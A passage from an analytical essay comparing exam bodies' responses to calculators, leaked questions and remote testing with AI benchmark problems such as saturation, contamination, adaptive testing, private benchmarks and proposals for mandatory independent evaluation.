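Opinion explains the SAT's exclusion of basic calculators until 1994 better than cost does, since they had been cheap for almost twenty years. In a 1979 survey that Suydam cites, only 50% of education professionals and 22% of parents and school board members approved of using calculators in tests. Western Australia allowed scientific calculators in its university entrance exams in the late 1970s. According to Kissane's *Graphics calculators in upper secondary courses* (1995), they cost more then, adjusted for inflation, than graphing calculators did in 1995.

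Money mattered more with graphing calculators, which cost around $80 in 1991. West describes students in Norfolk, Virginia, selling candy bars to buy some for their school. In 1993, teachers of 20% of high school mathematics classes said they needed graphing calculators but could not get them. *A Guide for Integrating the Graphing Calculator in the Advanced Placement Calculus* (Hilliard, 1994) adds that many teachers did not know how to use the calculators.

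The College Board required graphing calculators for the exam while some classes still lacked them. In 1995, Time reported, candidates without one had to sign a waiver promising not to challenge their scores. By 2000 the share of classes without the calculators they needed had fallen to 2%, and the exam's requirement may have contributed to the drop.

According to College Board, the AP Calculus committee says it can write a suitable exam for any given level of technology, so unequal calculators were a harder problem for it than writing questions. The equating problem that Dorans and Lawrence found in the SAT also had a technical solution.

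Cost was clearly important in three other cases. ETS couldn't find enough seats for its redesigned GRE, QCA looked for an alternative to hiring more than 1,000 extra examiners, and LSAC had to roughly double its places in test centres. The cost of writing new tests may also explain why the College Board reused American SATs abroad.

ETS already had ideas for redesigning the GRE. The SAT had dropped antonyms in 1994, in what Pew Research Center (2026) describes as a move away from rote memorisation, but the GRE kept them for another seventeen years. Removing them sooner would have made the lists of questions that candidates shared harder to memorise, though it would not have stopped candidates from sharing other questions.

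Other delays had different causes. Dartmouth needed several years of results to see the effects of its test-optional policy, and in England politicians largely decided when to remove calculators from part of the GCSE. In the AI cases, the main obstacle was technical. OpenAI's first repair of SWE-bench still left tests that rejected correct solutions, and AISI could not build a network that stayed hard.

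### Returning to an older format

Five of the fourteen cases ended, at least for now, with a return to an older format: calculator-free papers at GCSE, exams at GCSE, A-level exams after the pandemic, required test scores at Dartmouth, and test centres for the LSAT. AP Calculus has partly returned to its older format by expanding its calculator-free section. The GRE went back to paper in East Asia for almost nine years, then moved to a new computer format.

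The SAT first allowed calculators throughout the mathematics section. A later paper version partly reversed this by including a portion without them, but the digital test dropped that portion. None of the AI evaluators went back to an earlier test, since a test that models have already outgrown would be even less informative.

Some rule changes only look like a return to an earlier ban. The Casualty Actuarial Society, which examines insurance mathematicians in North America, first allowed calculators in 1982 and stopped allowing them in one computer-based exam in 2018. Candidates in such exams no longer needed a calculator because they had a spreadsheet, according to End's *Significant Moments in the History of Calculators on CAS Exams*.

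### Why these cases may mislead

Famous exams may adapt more slowly than most. Western Australia and the actuarial profession both allowed calculators in exams before AP Calculus first did in 1983, and Connecticut required them in a state test in 1986, eight years before the SAT allowed them. The body running a smaller exam has fewer candidates to equip and fewer universities to persuade. A history based on the SAT and GRE therefore probably exaggerates how long exam bodies usually take to adapt.

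The fourteen cases are also far from independent. ETS or the College Board ran the test in five of them, and English authorities ran it in four, so an apparently general pattern could reflect the habits of a few organisations. For example, the longest wait between an emergency measure and a lasting redesign falls from almost seventeen years to about ten if the two GRE cases are excluded.

Most of these changes had several causes. League tables and teachers' pay, along with the internet, contributed to the end of GCSE coursework, and LSAC changed its software at the same time as it ended home testing. The dates show the order of events but not how much each cause contributed.

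Everill warns of survivorship bias in the history of technology, where people study what survived and assume it was the best option. The TI-84 Plus, a graphing calculator from 2004, remains in classrooms partly because its maker worked closely with teachers, who did not want the technology to change too quickly. An exam format may similarly last because schools and universities are organised around it, so its survival is weak evidence that it measures the construct better than the alternatives would have.

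Some cases are still unfinished. SWE-bench Verified has no settled successor, the rules for A-level coursework are about to change, and the LSAT has been back in test centres for only four months. Averaging only the completed redesigns would make adaptation look faster than it is.

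## Which exam practices carry over to AI evaluation

Exam bodies have dealt with new tools, leaked questions and unsupervised candidates for half a century, so AI evaluators have good reason to borrow their practices. But a borrowed practice will probably work only if the AI failure has the same cause as the exam failure, and some failures that look alike have different causes.

### How the failures compare

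Calculators can make an exam fail in the same way as a saturated benchmark, because nearly every test taker gets the questions right. Examiners can ban calculators and go back to measuring what candidates can do alone, but evaluators have no separate device to ban once a model has learned to solve quadratics.

Saturation is more like a class that has mastered the syllabus. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark was valid, saturation means that models have solved the task, which is good news. A school can usually enter such a class for a harder exam that already exists, whereas AI evaluators often have to build a harder benchmark from scratch.

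Contamination is much closer to candidates remembering leaked questions, and fresh questions are the remedy for both. But in the earlier GRE example, it took 200 people to recover most of the question stock, whereas a single training run can take in an entire benchmark.

Testing a model can also leak the questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues explain that an evaluator who tests a model over the internet must send every question to the developer's servers. The developer can keep a copy, and the questions may end up in the next model's training data. Truong, Wang and colleagues are right that the risk is greater with AI than with human tests, where they think limited memory keeps leaks "relatively contained". But they underestimate leaks from human tests, since Chinese volunteers published edited lists of GRE questions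 by the end of each test day.

Rules on calculators correspond to rules on the software that a model may use. An evaluator decides whether the model can search the web or run code, how many attempts it gets and how much it may spend. These choices can affect scores more than a calculator does, since GPT-4's score on a version of SWE-bench varied about tenfold with the scaffold. Evaluators could copy the AP Calculus format and report results with and without tools. They could use the same questions both times, because a model that keeps no memory between runs can't carry anything over from the first.

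Exam practice carries over less well to tests of dangerous capabilities. The College Board designs AP Calculus around four functions that every candidate's calculator has, to keep the exam fair. A safety evaluator needs to know what a model could do with the best tools an attacker might plausibly have, even if no other model in the comparison had them.

### Adaptive testing

Zhuang and colleagues, two of whom work at ETS, want evaluators to test models adaptively, as the GRE tests people. Evaluators would use the answers of many existing models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They would then give a new model the question that would reveal most about a model of its estimated ability, and update the estimate after each answer.

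The test can stop once the estimate is precise enough. The estimate's standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A question with a discrimination of 1 gives at most 0.25 units of information, so a standard error of 0.3 takes about 44 such questions. With a discrimination of 2, each question gives up to 1 unit, and about 11 are enough. Much of the reduction in test length therefore comes from finding questions that discriminate well.

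Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, tried adaptive testing on five benchmarks with results from more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, 41 questions gave nearly the same estimates of ability as all 5,600. They say the method needs up to 90% fewer questions.

The full benchmark is an easy standard to beat, because 100 random questions also work fairly well. The table shows the two methods' average error in estimating ability. The last column is based on the assumption that the error from random questions is inversely proportional to the square root of their number.

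| Benchmark | Error with 100 random questions | Error with adaptive questions | Adaptive questions used | Random questions needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.167 | 0.155 | 70 | about 116 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.103 | 0.064 | 48 | about 259 |
| HellaSwag | 0.240 | 0.157 | 41 | about 234 |

By this measure, adaptive testing needed about three-fifths as many questions as random selection on WinoGrande and less than a fifth as many on the other two. That is still a useful saving. Zhuang and colleagues cite a figure of $10,000 or more than 4,000 hours of computing to run one model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. In their roadmap, Truong and colleagues cite a larger trial, with 172 models and 22 benchmarks, in which adaptive testing came within 2% of the full benchmarks' scores using 1% to 18% of the questions.

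Li and colleagues also found that adaptive methods can separate models with equal scores. Two models both got 83.3% on WinoGrande, but one had solved more of the hard questions, and its estimated ability was 1.2, compared with 0.6 for the other. Such differences seem to be more than noise, because when the researchers randomly split the WinoGrande questions into halves, the correlation between the halves was 0.98 for rankings by ability and 0.94 for rankings by score.

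None of this raises the ceiling of a benchmark, because once a model can answer every question in the stock, the software has no harder one to choose. The difficulty estimates also become less accurate for newer models. On ARC, a set of science questions, Li and colleagues estimated difficulty using models released before May 2024 and then tested later ones. The average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. A testing body can try out questions on this year's students because next year's will be much like them, but AI evaluators have to use models that will soon be out of date. They may also have only a few models to use, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulations of how that affects the estimates when the stock of questions is large.

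Zhuang and colleagues suggest that adaptive testing also limits contamination, because each model sees only some of the questions. But adaptive selection on the GRE showed the best questions repeatedly, which is a reason to doubt this. To reduce this repetition, Li and colleagues chose at random among the five most informative questions, and they report exposure rates below 12%. But if a question goes to 12% of models, a developer that submits 20 models has a 92% chance of receiving it at least once (1 − 0.88²⁰).

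### Private questions and a public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues would keep a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) private and publish its design, which is the definition of what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, for which the College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

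The paper gives an example of how public questions can inflate a score. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, so this is only an illustration, but such a gap would be very unlikely if the two sets were equally hard and the model had seen neither. The paper also draws on economic theory, in which hiding part of a scoring rule can make people spread their effort instead of working only on what counts toward the score. It compares five existing tests but does not measure how much its proposal would improve any of them.

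When test questions are private, outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to AI developers, so its customers' models could benefit if that data overlaps with the test questions. The American standards agency NIST tests face recognition software but has no product of its own among those tested. It keeps the test images secret and publishes detailed reports on the errors. NIST's testing is probably a better precedent for AI evaluation than the SAT, because NIST, like AI evaluators, tests companies' software.

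The public half of the SAT model may be harder to copy. The College Board can compare scores with first-year grades, which colleges produce anyway. AI evaluators have no equally convenient outcome to check a benchmark against. Epoch AI's grading of models on its own research tasks is the right kind of evidence, but it covers six models and one employer.

### Supervised tests with new questions each month

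*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI evaluations have no proctors, identity checks or appeals. It proposes PeerBench, a system that would use each question in only one round of testing, as ETS did with its paper GREs in East Asia.

A round would last about a month. Researchers who have registered and paid a deposit each write a private set of questions. They publish a code calculated from the questions. The code keeps the questions secret, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. The researchers then test the models and publish similar codes for the answers. A public random draw decides which questions each researcher must reveal early, so others can repeat the tests and look for cheating. At the end, the researchers publish all their questions and never use them for scoring again. A model counts only if its developer released it before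 the researchers began writing, so it can't have trained on the questions.

This is a convincing defence against contamination if the question writers are honest. A writer who leaked questions to a developer before the round would defeat it, which is why writers can lose their deposits and standing. PeerBench is a prototype, and its designers report no measurements of how well it works.

Wohnig and colleagues call for testing in a sealed environment, but in their design the researchers send questions to the developers' own servers. A dishonest developer could have a different model, or a person, answer them. The at-home LSAT had the same weakness, because the candidate controlled the room.

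Using every question only once creates another problem, because there are no anchor items to connect one month's scores with the next. Wohnig and colleagues leave the details of scoring to later work. AI evaluators have the advantage that they can give both tests to the same unchanged model, which, unlike a student, can't improve between them. If the model scores 70% on March's questions and 64% on April's, April's are about six points harder for that model. Using a range of models would give a better estimate.

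This works only if the old model is still available and unchanged. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Truong and colleagues' roadmap tracks GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark through 2023. The model's estimated ability rose from −0.63 in January to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 by November. Anyone who used "GPT-3.5" as a fixed standard that year would have mistaken changes in the model for changes in the test.

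### Publishing the answer to every question

Exam boards study how candidates answer individual questions, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that AI evaluators should publish question-by-question data on models. Each record would include the question, the exact input, the model's settings and tools, its response and the score. This would take little extra work, because evaluators already generate the data and usually discard it. The paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of 10.7 million responses by 444 models to more than 160,000 questions.

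These records can show that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. One part of bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, gives facts such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. The questions fell into groups according to which animal was the answer, and there would be no reason for this if they measured deduction. All 240 questions whose answer was "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 whose answer was "wolf" were in another. The scores therefore partly reflected how readily a model names a particular animal as frightening, and an average would not have revealed this.

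Releasing item-level data is the easiest of the four proposals to adopt, and OpenAI could have done so by releasing its verdicts on SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. The practice finds faults but does not fix them, and it conflicts with keeping questions private. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests releasing the data after a delay, or only to approved researchers. PeerBench's schedule would allow both privacy and release, since its questions become public once they no longer count. Evaluators with a permanent private test could at least publish which numbered questions each model got right. Outsiders could then find questions that do a poor job of separating strong models from weak ones, though they couldn't read the questions to see why.

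### The argument from history

The case for borrowing from exams rests on an argument with three premises.

1. Exam bodies recovered useful measures after technology broke their tests.
2. AI evaluators face the same failures.
3. A remedy that worked for exams will work for the same failure in AI.

If all three are true, evaluators should expect these practices to restore their tests too.

Exam bodies only partly restored their tests. England returned A-level grades almost to their 2019 standard. But GCSE history became more secure by giving up the long research essay, so its grades became reliable again but no longer measured everything that coursework had covered. The new GRE made question sharing harder but did not end it.

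The second is true of contamination and false of saturation. It also leaves out the faulty automatic marking that undermined SWE-bench.

The third depends on conditions that exam bodies could take for granted but AI evaluators lack. Exam candidates were about equally able from year to year, and exam bodies could decide who got a score and usually had years to redesign a test.

### A fixed test and a moving ability

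An exam board that writes a good set of questions can use the same level of difficulty for decades, but AI tests become too easy much sooner. METR's finding that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months gives a rough idea of how long a test stays useful. In the simple version of METR's formula, the best model's success rate on a task would rise from 50% to 80% after two doublings, or about seven months, and to 95% after a little over four doublings, or about 15 months. At 95%, the task would give less than a fifth as much information as it did at 50%.

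Keeping the questions secret delays saturation only slightly, because it prevents memorisation but not improvement. If models memorised 30% of the questions on a public test, they would score 95% after about 13 months, compared with 15 months on a secret test. Until then, the secret test would give much more accurate scores.

Such a short delay fits Akhtar and colleagues' finding that privacy did not prevent saturation, though they had only four private benchmarks to study. They suggest that private benchmarks may also saturate because developers can train for a familiar style of question without seeing the questions themselves. Either way, the finding is not an argument against keeping questions secret to prevent contamination.

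The exam bodies' timetables look far too slow by comparison. Even LSAC's return to test centres, one of the quickest lasting changes, took ten months. In that time, the success rate on the task above would rise from 50% to about 87%.

Exam bodies were arguably slow for reasons that don't apply to AI. ETS had to find seats, and the College Board had to wait for schools to change what they taught. AI evaluators have to do neither, and METR and AISI each produced harder tests in about half a year. At that pace they can keep measuring for a while, provided they start the next test before the current one fails. Even so, models beat AISI's network in every completed run.

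### Can AI write new questions fast enough?

If models improve quickly, they might also help evaluators write tests quickly. The slow part of making an exam question is often trying it out on people to find its difficulty. Truong and colleagues' roadmap cites a study that predicted the difficulty of reading questions from their text alone, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with measured difficulty. They explain about 59% of the variation, enough to sort easy questions from hard ones but not to replace trials on people. The roadmap says that nobody has tested the approach on more complex tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, and those are the tasks AI evaluators most need.

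AI evaluators can also try out a question on dozens of existing models in an afternoon, but they want questions that will test more capable models. If every current model fails a question, it might suit the next generation, be far too hard, or be faulty.

Choosing questions because current models fail them also distorts comparisons between models. Wohnig and colleagues make this criticism of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that five chosen models had all failed. Suppose models A and B can each solve half of all tasks, and one's successes are unrelated to the other's. On a test made only of tasks that A failed, A scores zero and B scores 50%. A new model can therefore appear to be a large improvement merely because nobody used it to choose the questions.

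*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also raises concerns about the quality of questions written by AI. A question is useful only if the evaluator knows the right answer or can check it. Checking can be easy in mathematics, where a computer can verify even a proof that no person could have found. But an AI-written task about judgment or research strategy still needs an expert to mark it, and experts' marking speed does not keep pace with improvements in AI. AI help is therefore likely to speed up test writing most in mathematics and parts of programming, where scoring is easiest to automate.

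### Who can make a developer sit the test?

A student who wants a GCSE has to take the exam on the board's terms, but AI developers usually choose which benchmarks to run, which settings to use and which results to publish. They can also test many versions of a model before publishing a score. According to Truong, Wang and colleagues, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and published only the strongest version's score.

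Selection like this raises scores even when nobody has seen the questions. If 27 models can each solve 80% of a certain kind of task, and each is tested on a different random set of 500, the highest score will typically be between 83% and 84%. An evaluator could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing all of them, but only if developers have to accept the rule.

If the law required outside testing, evaluators would have some of an exam board's power. Such a requirement is far from certain in the United States or Britain. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. California's law lets companies design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). CSIS's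 *Toward a Federal Framework* found that by June 2026 stricter state bills had failed, while laws that resembled what companies already did had passed.

Massachusetts might go further and require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The state Senate passed a provision requiring this in July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), but the House version of the bill has no such provision. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, or the bill lapses.

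The FRONTIER Act was introduced in Congress and sent to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would require large developers to have an independent audit every year, and the very largest to pay a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessment. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors, who would verify safety procedures and compliance with the law, to accounting firms. Unlike an exam, such an audit could confirm that a developer had followed its safety plan without finding out what the model can do.

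Britain's AISI already tests models, but the government doesn't want to make independent testing compulsory. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that a British law could restrict access to models developed abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). A developer that refuses a test can withhold its product from a whole country. Exam boards don't face this threat, because a student who refuses an exam mainly harms their own prospects. The threat is less credible in the United States, where many leading developers are based and have most to lose by leaving.

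Requiring developers to accept testing would also achieve little without a good test. A law that named a particular benchmark could be out of date within a year or two, just as the College Board's list of banned calculator features was out of date by 2025. Ofqual's approach to calculators would last longer, because it requires exam boards to keep their exams fit for purpose and leaves the details to them. An equivalent AI law would require developers to give outside testers access and let the testers choose and replace the tests. The regulator would then need enough expertise of its own to notice when a test had stopped working.
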